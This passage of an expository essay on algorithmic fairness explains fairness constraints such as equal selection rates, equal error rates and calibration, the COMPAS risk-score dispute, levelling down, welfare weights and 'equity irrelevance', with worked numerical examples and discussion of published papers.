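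Unlike a quota, the bonus does not fix how many minority applicants the system selects. In simulations where these applicants became less qualified, the system learned this and selected far fewer of them. When Li and colleagues instead required the standard predictor's selections to match the racial mix of the applicants, its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10 percent.

If the company explored, it would make about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than with the standard predictor, at least at first. Applicants with familiar records would lose some interviews. The people the company experiments on risk little, since a failed interview takes only a few hours, but a borrower who defaults on an experimental loan could lose a home. Rivals could also hire the talented people a firm discovers without paying for the search, so firms may explore less than would be best for everyone.

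### What perfect data would leave

If the firm could foresee exactly who would stay, it would train 70 of every 100 men and 45 of every 100 women. With the interviewers' ratings, it trained 80 and 30. Perfect information would therefore halve the gap. The other half reflects a real difference in who stays.

Predictions can help cause real differences, though. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, compared people on either side of a cutoff that determines whether an extra credit inquiry counts against them. Among people with earlier black marks on their records, a counted inquiry raised the default rate over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points. For this group, they attribute at least 13 percent of the relationship between scores and default to the scores themselves. More precise records of default would not remove that effect.

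Better measurement can also be intrusive. An assessor could value homes more accurately by inspecting every kitchen, and a lender could judge risk better by reading every bank statement. The burden falls most heavily on people who are poorly described by existing data. Under the retesting plan, for example, applicants from B sit three tests while applicants from A sit one. The organisation also has to record who belongs to B before it can discover that the test works worse for them.

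## What do fairness constraints require, and what do they cost?

Giving every applicant from B three tests may cost more than the organisation will pay, and sometimes no better test exists. The organisation can still keep its data and restrict how it uses them by adding a fairness constraint. This is a statistical condition across groups that a rule must satisfy while it maximises accuracy or another objective. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (Bian and You, 2025) lists 20 measures of fairness, most of them written for yes-or-no outcomes and a single trait such as race or sex. Much of the debate has been about three conditions.

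### Equal selection, equal errors, equal meaning

We write $G$ for a person's group, $Y$ for the outcome (1 or 0), $R$ for the score, and $D$ for the decision, which is 1 if the rule selects or flags the person.

| Constraint | What must be equal across groups | Moral idea |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | $P(D=1\mid G)$ | The groups have an equal claim to what the rule hands out |
| Equal error rates | $P(D=1\mid Y=0,G)$ and $P(D=1\mid Y=1,G)$ | People who turn out alike should run the same risk of a mistake |
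| Calibration | $P(Y=1\mid R,G)$ | A score should mean the same thing whoever gets it |

The firm that used interviewers' ratings to choose workers for training satisfied calibration, but its selection rates and error rates differed widely between men and women.

*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) sets out what someone has to believe for such a constraint to be fair. Equal selection rates make sense if the groups were born with the same potential, if unjust circumstances produced the difference between them, and if everyone gains from being selected. A job interview may meet these conditions, but a preventive treatment with severe side effects doesn't, because not everyone who receives it benefits. If one group gets a disease more often because its members can't buy decent food nearby, treating both groups at the same rate would withhold treatment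 from some of the people the injustice put at risk.

Requiring equal error rates rests on a different belief, that people with the same outcome deserve the same treatment. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) make this case for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. If people who will not reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those in the higher-scoring group have done nothing to warrant the difference. This argument assumes that the records show who reoffended.

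The case for calibration is that without it, a decision-maker has a reason to read the same score differently for different groups. But calibration alone does little to prevent discrimination. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) gives an example. Suppose 20 percent of Black defendants and 20 percent of white defendants would reoffend, and a court detains everyone whose risk score is above 30 percent. An official who wants every white defendant released could use Black defendants' records to give them scores of 10, 20 or 40 percent, while ignoring white defendants' records and scoring them all at 20 percent. The scores would be calibrated and the cutoff would be the same for everyone, but the court would detain only Black defendants.

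### Why the constraints conflict

For yes-or-no decisions, the counterpart of calibration is equal precision, where precision is the share of flagged people who really have the outcome. Take a group with base rate $p$, a rule with true positive rate $t$ (the share of people with the outcome whom it flags) and precision $v$. Out of everyone in the group, the rule correctly flags a share $pt$. For each correct flag there are $(1-v)/v$ wrong ones, so it wrongly flags a share $pt(1-v)/v$. Dividing by the share of people without the outcome, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

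$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot t$$

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova pointed out that when two groups have equal precision and equal true positive rates, the ratio of their false positive rates depends only on their base rates.

Suppose that in each of two groups, a rule flags 60 percent of the people who have the outcome, and 60 percent of its flags are correct. The base rates are 50 and 30 percent. Of 100 people in the first group, the rule flags 30 of the 50 with the outcome and 20 of the 50 without it, a false positive rate of 40 percent. Of 100 people in the second group, it flags 18 of the 30 with the outcome and 12 of the 70 without it, a false positive rate of about 17 percent. The builder could lower the first group's false positive rate to 17 percent and keep its true positive rate the same, but then 78 percent of flags would be correct in the first group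 and 60 percent in the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for scores. Let $x$ be the average score of people without the outcome and $y$ the average score of people with it. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate:

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-y)$$

The counterpart of equal error rates is to require that $x$ and $y$ also be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, $x$ must then equal both $1-y$ and $\tfrac{3}{7}(1-y)$, which is possible only if $y=1$ and $x=0$, meaning perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, all the conditions can be satisfied only if the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that nearly satisfying the conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

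The training firm's predictions were 0.8 for people with high ratings and 0.3 for people with low ones, and these were correct for both sexes. The result can still look strange, because the men who would leave had the same average prediction, 0.57, as the women who would stay.

Equal selection rates also conflict with the other constraints. A rule selects a share $p\,t+(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$ of a group, where $p$ is the group's base rate and $t$ is the rule's true positive rate. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, their selection rates must differ unless $t=\text{FPR}$, in which case the rule is no better than a lottery.

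### The price of equal selection

Groups A and B have the same base rate, since the same number of people in each have a skill above 60. But their tests differ in quality, and that alone is enough for a fairness constraint to reduce accuracy. Suppose the organisation must select the same share of each group and fill the same number of places as before.

Within a group, the best it can do is still to take the people with the highest predictions. If it had passed over someone in B and taken a less promising person from B instead, swapping the two would raise expected skill and leave both selection rates unchanged. So each group gets a cutoff, and the required selection rate of 5.1 percent fixes where it lies. Predictions have a standard deviation of 7.07 in A and 5 in B, and the top 5.1 percent of a normal distribution begins 1.638 standard deviations above the mean:

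$$50+1.638\times7.07\approx61.6,\qquad 50+1.638\times5\approx58.2$$

The last column of the table shows the cutoffs that would instead give people with a skill above 60 the same chance of passing in both groups, a condition often called equal opportunity.

| | No constraint | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on predicted skill in A | 60 | 61.6 | 62.4 |
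| Cutoff on predicted skill in B | 60 | 58.2 | 57.7 |
| Selection rate in A | 7.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| Selection rate in B | 2.3% | 5.1% | 6.1% |
| Of those above 60 in A, share selected | 33% | 23% | 19% |
| Of those above 60 in B, share selected | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| Mean skill of everyone selected | 62.9 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

The organisation's gain over random selection falls by about 4 percent under equal selection and by about 15 percent when the group label is hidden. Equal selection reduces the gain less because the organisation can still use the label to interpret each score correctly.

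Selecting the same share of each group also disadvantages some individuals. The last person selected from A has a predicted skill of 61.6, and the last from B has 58.2. Someone in A with a prediction of 60 therefore loses out to people in B with lower predictions, and will say that the organisation held the two groups to different standards. Equal selection rates still don't give able people equal chances, because the test is worse at identifying them in B. To equalise those chances, the organisation has to select a larger share of B than of A.

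The people selected from B would also be visibly less skilled on average than those selected from A (60.3 against 64.5 under equal selection rates), even though the groups are equally able. When people choose whether to train, equal selection rates can weaken their incentive to do so, as in Coate and Loury's patronizing equilibrium.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these constraints concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe. It gives criminal defendants in the United States risk scores from 1 to 10, based on more than 100 factors, including age and criminal history but not race. Judges in many places consult such tools when deciding whom to release before trial.

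In May 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have been rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

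Northpointe and other critics replied that ProPublica was using the wrong test, because a given score meant the same risk of rearrest for both races. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found that among defendants who scored 7, police later rearrested 60 percent of the white defendants and 61 percent of the Black ones. The critics added that error rates will usually differ between groups when one has a higher rate of rearrest.

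ProPublica objected to unequal error rates, Northpointe defended calibration, and both had their numbers right. When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect score can't be calibrated and also have equal error rates. The theorem doesn't determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one.

It also doesn't show what would be lost by equalizing error rates. To estimate this loss, Corbett-Davies and colleagues add 1 for detaining someone who would otherwise commit a violent crime and subtract $c$ for each person detained. Without constraints, the best rule is to detain everyone whose risk is above $c$, whatever their race. If detention rates or false positive rates must be equal across races, they prove that the best rule sets a separate cutoff for each race.

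The swap used for groups A and B explains the result for equal detention rates, but equal false positive rates require another step. Suppose a rule detains some low-risk people and releases some high-risk people of the same race. Releasing a low-risk person removes more expected false positives than detaining a high-risk person adds. The court can therefore detain more people in total without increasing the expected number of false positives, so the expected increase in detentions consists entirely of people who would have committed a violent crime.

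The researchers used records of 3,377 Black and white defendants from Broward County. They built a risk model that did not use race and ranked defendants slightly more accurately than COMPAS. They then compared rules that each detain 30 percent of defendants. The single-cutoff rule detained 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no later arrest for a violent crime, it detained 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The table shows what would be lost under each constraint, compared with the single-cutoff rule.

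| Constraint | Share of detainees whom the single cutoff would release | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Each rule detains 300 of every 1,000 defendants, but equal detention rates would detain about 51 people whom the single cutoff would release, and release about 51 riskier people in their place.

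That is a real drawback, but the figures cover only part of what matters. The calculation treats all violent crimes as equally bad and all detentions as equally harmful, and it leaves out long-term effects on families and neighbourhoods. It also holds the number of detainees fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that a court could instead supervise more people outside jail, or offer them services that make reoffending less likely.

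### Is the cost overstated?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, object that such estimates count arrests rather than crimes. If police are more likely to arrest Black offenders than white ones, a fairness constraint can make a rule worse at predicting arrests without making it worse at predicting crimes.

Separate cutoffs can hold two groups to the same standard when arrest data measure their offending differently. Suppose that within two years police arrest 60 percent of offenders in one group and 40 percent in another, and never arrest the innocent. A 30 percent chance of rearrest then means a 50 percent chance of offending in the first group and a 75 percent chance in the second. A court that detains everyone above 30 percent is holding the heavily policed group to a stricter standard. Raising that group's cutoff to 45 percent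 would hold both groups to the same one. Weerts and colleagues make the same point about hiring, where separate cutoffs can undo unequal treatment rather than create it if managers mark down one group's appraisals.

How much a fairness constraint helps depends on how biased the arrests are, which the constraint does not measure. Equalizing detention rates requires the same adjustment whether police bias explains all of the difference in arrests or none of it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, but they argue that it does not reduce safety as long as it corrects for no more than the bias in the arrests.

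Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's clearest evidence of bias in arrest data concerns drugs. By one estimate they cite, Black people make up 12.5 percent of illegal drug users but 29 percent of drug arrests. This is a serious objection to COMPAS's recidivism scale, which counts any new misdemeanour or felony. It applies much less to Corbett-Davies and colleagues' 9 percent figure, which counts only arrests for violent crimes. On violence, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research that finds no higher rate among Black people after controlling for factors such as poverty and neighbourhood crime. That is good evidence against the idea that race itself makes people violent. But to estimate how many crimes a rule would allow, a court needs the actual rates among defendants, including whatever part poverty explains.

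They also required equal selection rates on the COMPAS data, and accuracy fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black defendants and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone else. They apparently measured accuracy against COMPAS's own high or low ratings, because the records they used don't show who was rearrested. If so, the fall shows only how far the new model departs from COMPAS, not whether the constraint would increase crime.

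They made a further comparison using records of rearrest within two years. The article defines a "positive" prediction in two opposite ways, but its counts make sense only if the word means low risk. With that meaning, the counts for 1,244 defendants are as follows.

| | Without a constraint | With equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants rated low risk | 65% | 98% |
| Other defendants rated low risk | 87% | 99% |
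| Rated low risk but rearrested | 231 of 441 | 421 of 441 |
| Rated high risk but not rearrested | 90 of 803 | 3 of 803 |
| Ratings that were correct | 74% | 66% |

The constrained model treats the groups alike because it rates almost everybody low risk. A rule that rated every defendant low risk would have been right 65 percent of the time. Someone might reasonably prefer that rule to COMPAS, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say their results can support giving up automated risk assessment altogether. But the constrained model isn't evidence that a court can equalize selection rates without making its risk score less useful.

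Their test of equal error rates supports them better. Accuracy in predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly rated high risk fell from 27 to 8 percent for Black defendants and from 10 to 3 percent for others. However, the error rates were still unequal, and the constrained model rated only half as many people high risk. It wrongly rated 102 fewer people high risk but missed 110 more who were rearrested. Much of the change therefore came from leniency towards everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed to separate these effects.

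None of these numbers measure offending, because nobody has records of crimes that never led to an arrest. So the claim that constraints don't make predictions of crime worse rests on the argument about biased arrests, not on the experiment. The loss of accuracy may still be smaller than it appears from a single comparison, since a developer who searches can sometimes find another model that is equally accurate and less unequal.

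Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also make a causal claim. By matching or reweighting people with similar characteristics, they estimate that being Black raises a defendant's COMPAS score by 12 to 19 percent. These methods work only if the researchers have accounted for everything else that affects the score and differs between the groups. They say they control for criminal history, but their list of variables contains no measure of it, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues name prior arrests as one reason more Black defendants have high risk scores.

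A simpler reason for doubt is that COMPAS doesn't use race, so two defendants with identical inputs should get identical scores. Any gap in scores between "similar" people must come from inputs the comparison left out. Those inputs may well reflect biased policing, which would make the gap what Bohren, Hull and Imas call systemic discrimination. But the estimate can't show how much of the gap comes from policing and how much from what defendants did.

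### Levelling down

Suppose the organisation choosing between A and B had to equalise both kinds of error. Separate cutoffs can't do this, because the test is better for A at any useful cutoff. Without a better test for B, the organisation has to make its decisions about A worse, for instance by adding random noise to A's scores until they are as unreliable as B's. A well-known method by Moritz Hardt and colleagues has a similar effect. It gives each group two cutoffs and randomly picks one for each person.

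Philosophers call this levelling down. The objection to it, associated with Derek Parfit, is that valuing equality for its own sake implies that making the better-off worse off is in one way an improvement, even when it helps nobody. In Weerts and colleagues' medical example, a hospital that misdiagnoses more people in group A to match its record with group B harms patients in A and helps no one in B. Randomising also means that two people with the same symptoms or the same score can get different decisions. Hardt's method limits this to people whose scores lie between the two cutoffs, but that interval can cover a whole group.

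Weerts and colleagues offer a partial reply for cases where places are limited. If an employer mistakenly turns away someone from A, a place opens up for someone else, who may come from B. If B has suffered historical injustice, members of A might even owe members of B that chance. The table shows that the able members of B do gain in the two-group example when the number of places is fixed.

| | No constraint | Equal selection rates | Noise added to A's scores |
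|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of selection for someone in A with skill 70 | 50% | 38% | 23% |
| Chance of selection for someone in B with skill 70 | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| Mean skill of everyone selected | 62.9 | 62.4 | 60.3 |

But separate cutoffs already give B this gain. Adding noise to A's scores only moves places from able people in A to less able people in A. Scarcity is therefore a reason to move places from A to B, but not to make A's scores less accurate.

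A better defence of the constraint is that it gives the organisation a stronger incentive to find a better test. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that those who build and use predictors should bear the consequences of the predictors' errors, because this gives them a reason to improve. With an equally good test for both groups, the mean skill of those selected would be 64.5. That is 1.6 points higher than an organisation would get with the current test and no constraint, and 4.2 points higher than it would get if it had to add noise to A's scores. The constraint might therefore lead to better data, even though nobody would want to live with it for long. The argument fails if no better test exists, and in a hospital, patients in A would bear the harm while everyone waited for one.

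Some people will accept levelling down because they value equality for its own sake, like the egalitarian who would ban a medical test that helps both groups. But even they would probably accept one extra misdiagnosis in A for the sake of equality more readily than a thousand. A strict constraint can't take that preference into account, because it must hold however many extra misdiagnoses it causes. Lily Hu and Yiling Chen have shown that tightening a constraint can even leave both groups worse off.

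## What changes when the values go into the objective?

Someone who would accept one extra misdiagnosis for the sake of equality, but not a thousand, has in mind a rate at which to trade accuracy for equality, and an objective can include that rate. *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) therefore starts with a planner who specifies how much each outcome is worth and for whom. It then derives the rule that produces the most value, much as economists do when they analyse taxes.

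### Weights become cutoffs

The planner has places for a share $C$ of the population. For people in group $g$ with other characteristics $x$, let $\theta(g,x)$ be the average outcome the planner cares about, such as output on the job. Let $t(g,x)$ be their chance of getting a place and $P(g,x)$ their share of the population. The planner chooses $t$ to maximise

$$\sum_{g,x}\psi_g\,\theta(g,x)\,t(g,x)\,P(g,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{g,x}t(g,x)\,P(g,x)\le C$$

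The number $\psi_g$ is the group's welfare weight. A planner who sets it at 1 for group A and 1.2 for group B values output from a member of B 20 percent more than the same output from a member of A. The planner might do this because members of B are already worse off, or because they face discrimination that the model leaves out.

Each person selected uses one place and adds $\psi_g\theta$ to the total, so the planner should hand out places in descending order of $\psi_g\theta$. If the last person selected has a weighted outcome of $\lambda$, the rule is to select everyone with

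$$\theta(g,x)>\frac{\lambda}{\psi_g}$$

Giving a group a higher weight lowers its cutoff. The planner doesn't know $\theta$ and must estimate it from data, but the weights don't affect that estimate. Two planners who disagree completely about the weights will therefore want the same predictor, the most accurate one they can get, with group membership among its inputs. A concern for equity changes how the planner uses the predictions but not how the predictor is trained, a result Rambachan and colleagues call "equity irrelevance".

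The organisation selecting from groups A and B could state its values as a bonus, counting each selected member of B as worth 3.4 extra points of skill. It would interpret scores as before, add 3.4 to every prediction for B, and fill its places from the top. The cutoffs in predicted skill would be 61.6 for A and 58.2 for B, so 5.1 percent of each group would get in, just as when the organisation had to select equal shares. An earlier paper by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues similarly put a value on the share of places that go to a disadvantaged group.

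The average place is then worth 64.1 points, counting the bonus. Accurate information can't hurt a planner who is free to decide how to use it. If the organisation had hidden group membership to help B, B would have received 78 percent of the places, but the average place would have been worth only 63.6 points.

A bonus and a weight can lead to different decisions. If output is proportional to skill, a weight of about 1.06 on B has the same effect as the bonus. But suppose the organisation loses money on anyone whose skill is below 60. It would then expect to lose money on the last person selected from B, whose predicted skill is 58.2, and a heavier weight on B would make that loss count for more. Someone who sets a weight cares more about B's gains and losses, while someone who sets a bonus wants B to have more of the places. A bank that gave extra weight to Black borrowers' welfare would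 be more careful about lending to those likely to default and lose their homes, but one that added a bonus for each loan to a Black borrower would be more willing to lend to them.

### Biased records

The result also covers records that misstate the true outcome. If supervisors rate members of B 5 points too low, a planner who knows this can add the points back. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the planner should ignore the records only if the planner believes the measured outcome carries no information about the true one. With enough data, the planner can accurately predict the measured outcome and then convert those predictions into predictions of the true outcome.

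The conversion depends on beliefs that the planner can't check against the records. A hospital with only spending data would have to judge how much illness each level of spending represents for each kind of patient. Knowing how far away patients live can mislead a builder who treats cost as need, but a planner who knows how distance affects spending can correct for it. The advice to use every input is safe only for someone who can make that correction.

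Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, describe two ways to build such a system. In their mortgage example, a bank can first predict each applicant's chance of repaying and then choose the loans that maximise social welfare. Or it can put welfare into the training itself, by minimising

$$\text{prediction loss}-\lambda\times\text{social welfare}$$

where $\lambda$ now sets how much welfare counts against accuracy. This produces decisions in a single step, but it mixes facts with values. A bank that looked at a favourable output couldn't tell whether the applicant was a good risk or a high priority, and it would have to retrain the system whenever its priorities changed.

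### What the result assumes

Equity irrelevance holds only if the planner controls the decision. If someone with different values sets the cutoffs, the planner may have reason to influence the predictions that person sees.

The planner must also be free to set different cutoffs for different groups. If the law requires one cutoff in predicted skill for everybody, an organisation that wants to select more southerners can adjust only the prediction. It may then leave out applicants' addresses, even though this makes the prediction less accurate.

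Rambachan and colleagues stress that they assume agreement about the outcome. People may disagree, for instance, about whether a court deciding whom to release before trial should consider only how released defendants behave. In *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the same researchers say that their irrelevance results are "limited by their assumptions", and they give two readings of the health-care case. The tool's builders may have chosen cost because it was convenient, in which case they needed a better measure of health. Or cost may have been the right outcome for hospitals and insurers but the wrong one for society, in which case correcting the records won't resolve the conflict between their goals.

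Finally, the model treats the population as fixed, though a policy can change it. In Coate and Loury's model, for instance, paying employers to promote members of B can give those workers less reason to train. The planner then needs to know how people would respond to other cutoffs, and even perfect predictions about the present population don't include that information.

### A bonus and a constraint can come apart

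With B's original test, a 3.4-point bonus leads to the same decisions as requiring equal selection rates. Suppose the organisation finds the better test, which is as accurate for B as for A, and keeps the same number of places.

| | Old test, either rule | Better test, equal selection rates | Better test, bonus of 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff on predicted skill in A | 61.6 | 61.6 | 63.6 |
| Cutoff on predicted skill in B | 58.2 | 61.6 | 60.2 |
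| Selection rate in A | 5.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Selection rate in B | 5.1% | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Mean skill of everyone selected | 62.4 | 64.5 | 64.2 |

The constraint now has no effect, because the organisation would select equal shares anyway. The bonus still moves places to B, which ends up with 73 percent of the total. If B's test had become noisier instead, with a variance of 900, equal selection would have required a cutoff for B 6.4 points below A's. An organisation with a bonus of 3.4 would not have lowered B's cutoff that far.

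Either rule could be right, depending on what the organisation wants. If it wants members of B to hold more places, and would give up as much as 3.4 points of skill for each one, the bonus is correct and B's 73 percent is not a mistake. If it wants the two groups to have equal shares, and chose 3.4 only because that number happened to produce them, it has stated the wrong value. It could instead subtract a penalty that grows with the gap between the selection rates. B's advantage would then disappear once the gap closed, and the organisation would still limit how much skill it gave up to close it.

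### The weights implied by other rules

Builders who never think about welfare weights, meaning how much each person's gain counts, still make decisions that favour some people over others. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) proves that for any set of decisions a trained classifier makes, there are welfare weights that would lead a planner with the same number of places to make the same decisions. For a yes-or-no decision, each selected person's weight multiplied by their gain must be at least as large as the same product for anyone turned away. If a loan is worth 10 units of welfare to a poor applicant and 5 to a rich one, and the classifier lends only to the rich one, it implicitly gives the rich applicant at least twice the weight.

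Similarly, for groups A and B, the difference between their cutoffs in predicted skill is the bonus that would justify the rule.

| Rule (old test) | Cutoff in A | Cutoff in B | Implied bonus for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff on predicted skill | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Equal selection rates | 61.6 | 58.2 | 3.4 |
| Equal true positive rates | 62.4 | 57.7 | 4.7 |
| Group membership hidden | 64.1 | 57.1 | 7.1 |

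An organisation that hides group membership because it doesn't want to favour anybody makes the same decisions as one that values each place for B at 7.1 points of skill, but it doesn't necessarily hold that value. By Hu and Chen's theorem, such weights exist for any allocation, even one made by lottery, so they describe the decisions rather than anyone's motives. They still show what a defender of the rule would have to justify. It is harder to find a group bonus that justifies an allocation than to find individual weights that do. No bonus for B would justify adding noise to A's scores, because some of the skill lost does nothing for B.

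Hu and Chen also studied what happens when a builder tightens a fairness constraint. They used support vector machines, classifiers that draw a boundary between two classes of cases, and measured each group's welfare by the share of its members who get the favourable decision. Some stricter constraints worsen the classifier's fit without changing any decision. Others reduce the number of favourable decisions in one group or both. In census records on income, the welfare of men and of women rose and fell as the constraint tightened, and some "fairer" classifiers were worse for both groups than less fair ones. A builder who always prefers the fairer classifier therefore violates the Pareto principle, under which a planner should choose whatever everyone prefers.

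This can happen because the constraint limits the gap between the groups, not how well either group does. Say a lender approves 50 percent of A and 30 percent of B, and must halve the gap. It could approve 45 and 35 percent, or 35 and 25 percent, and the second option hurts both groups. When the number of places is fixed, the groups can't both lose places, since every place A loses goes to B. Hu and Chen's measure also counts every favourable decision as a benefit, although a borrower who later defaults may have been better off without the loan.

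### Do fairness definitions protect profits?

Kasy (2024) argues in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality* that most definitions of fairness encode the decision-maker's interest in profit, not the interests of disadvantaged groups. In Kasy's first hypothetical case, a company promotes the employees it predicts will add most to profits. It passes over two Black employees because it predicts that one is more likely to have children and the other to care for elderly relatives, making them less available outside regular hours. An economist finds no discrimination, because the algorithm maximises profit as intended. In the second case, a university admits students by their predicted grades but uses different cutoffs for different groups, to partly correct for the historical underrepresentation of minority students. An auditor calls this biased, because it treats applicants with the same predicted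 grades differently.

Kasy argues that both verdicts treat bias as a departure from the decision-maker's own objective. Equal error rates, for example, allow an employer to treat people differently when their "merit", meaning their contribution to profit, differs. Kasy would ask instead how the decisions change the welfare of the people they affect. A common way to favour those who are worse off is to add up the logarithm of each person's income. A promotion worth $10,000 a year then counts almost twice as much for someone earning $30,000 as for someone earning $60,000.

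Rambachan and colleagues weight the outcome the decision-maker already cares about, such as output, whereas Kasy changes the outcome itself. Under Kasy's approach, the company would have to predict how a promotion would affect each employee's life, so it would need different records and a different predictor. This is consistent with equity irrelevance, which takes the outcome as given.

Kasy supports the charge with a theorem about the gap between a firm's profit and what it would earn if it knew everyone's productivity. As that gap approaches zero, the differences between groups in error rates and in precision must approach zero too, so a firm that maximised profit perfectly would also satisfy these definitions of fairness.

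The best reply is that real firms are far from that point. Suppose two equally large groups have base rates of 50 and 30 percent, and the wage is half of what a productive worker produces. Even if the firm misjudges only 2 percent of applicants, the groups' true positive rates can still differ by as much as 21 percentage points under the theorem. The training firm earned all it could from its interviewers' ratings, yet its false negative rate was far higher for women than for men. Equalising the two rates without better information would have reduced its profit, so the constraint can't be equivalent to profit maximisation.

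The outcome in these definitions doesn't have to be profit. If it is illness, equal true positive rates give equally sick people the same chance of help. If it is reoffending, equal false positive rates protect defendants who would not have reoffended. Kasy's criticism is strongest where the outcome is profit, as in the promotion case. Kasy also exempts equal selection rates, which don't depend on merit, and sees a role for an objective that weighs both profit and the welfare of those affected.

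### Rights that act as limits

In a weighted objective, a large enough gain can outweigh any harm. In the highway example, even a planner who counted harm to Black drivers double would allow racial profiling if catching a courier was worth enough. A larger weight would not satisfy someone who thinks drivers have a right not to be stopped because of their race. The philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as "side constraints", limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal.

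*On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) shows how to write down such a view. The planner first removes the forbidden actions from the options and then maximises value over the rest. A rule against stopping drivers because of their race is one example. Unlike a requirement of equal error rates, it limits what the police may do to each driver and doesn't require any statistics to match across groups. Card and Smith add that people who believe in such limits have trouble justifying the particular ones they choose, and that keeping to them sometimes produces worse outcomes.

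If the objective gave infinite weight to an innocent person's right not to be detained, a court could never detain anyone, because every prediction leaves some chance of innocence. A right can be a strict limit only if it forbids something the decision-maker controls, such as using race or detaining someone without a hearing.

Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, want to rely much more on boundaries. They object to depending on any single number (a "scalar") to make algorithms fair, because people hold different values and societies don't maximise any one thing. They would copy the legal system, which prohibits some conduct and reacts quickly when new problems appear. They accept that one simple objective can be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner.

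One argument comes from statistics. Charles Stein and a colleague showed that when estimating three or more unrelated averages, you can lower the total expected squared error by letting each estimate depend on the others. But this can make the estimate of an unusual average worse. Similarly, a builder who minimises total error over several groups may make the system less accurate for the group least like the rest.

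This is a good argument against having only one number, but an organisation that sets boundaries still has to choose. With 51 places for 1,000 applicants, it may rule out every practice it considers wrong and still have many permissible ways to fill the places.

### Values without a common scale

An objective also has to rank every pair of options as better, worse or equal. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks some options are none of these. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, builds on her example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely by taste. After trying both, you may find that neither tastes better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to the pie, such as whipped cream, should make you choose it. But you may prefer pie with cream to plain pie and still not prefer it to the sorbet. Chang calls the pie and the sorbet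 "on a par" in this case.

The same can happen to a committee choosing a selection rule for groups A and B. Replacing a single cutoff on predicted skill with equal selection rates raises B's share of the places from 22 to 50 percent and lowers mean skill from 62.9 to 62.4. The committee may think that neither rule is better, and may still think so if mean skill under the single cutoff rises to 63. But any fixed bonus ranks the two rules, with equal selection rates ranked higher if the bonus is above about 1.7 points and the single cutoff ranked higher if it is below.

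Goodman argues that the choice between definitions of fairness is hard in this way, so no calculation can make it and nothing outside us settles it. People have to commit to one definition, and that commitment gives them a new reason to follow it. Some philosophers reject parity and think such comparisons are only vague. On either view, the committee's judgement fits a range of bonuses better than a single number. The committee can still pick one number and build a system that follows it, as Goodman allows, but it can't claim to have discovered the right one.

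### Who sets the weights?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed machines that start out uncertain about human values and learn them from people's choices, which would avoid having to name weights. Goodman objects that if people form some preferences only in the act of choosing, their earlier choices can't reveal those preferences.

A more basic problem in hiring is that a manager's choices alone aren't enough to distinguish values from beliefs. Suppose a manager uses cutoffs of 61.6 for group A and 58.2 for group B. The manager may value each place for B at 3.4 points, or may believe that the test underrates B. Similarly, a pay gap alone wasn't enough to distinguish dislike of a group from a mistaken belief about it. Even a system that correctly inferred the weights of a manager who disliked group B would continue to disadvantage B.

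Viviano and Bradic (2020), in *Fair Policy Targeting*, argue that specific group weights would be hard to justify to the public. Their planner first rejects every policy that could be improved for one group without hurting the other, then picks the fairest of those that remain. Suppose pupils belong to two equally large groups, A and B, and a school programme has places for 30 percent of them. The programme raises scores by 4 points for pupils in A and 2 points for pupils in B. If fairness means equal average gains, admitting nobody is perfectly fair, but the planner has already rejected that policy. The fairest policy left admits 20 percent of A and 40 percent of B, so that each group gains 0.8 points on average. A planner using weights would choose this policy only if a point for B counted exactly twice as much as a point for A. Their method therefore still gives B double weight, but the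 public can debate the definition of fairness instead of the weight.

Card and Smith conclude that advocating any particular measure of value is "fundamentally a political act". If so, we need a fair procedure for choosing the weights, and even a good argument for a particular number may not be enough. A vote, the obvious procedure, would let the majority decide how much B's interests count if B is a minority.

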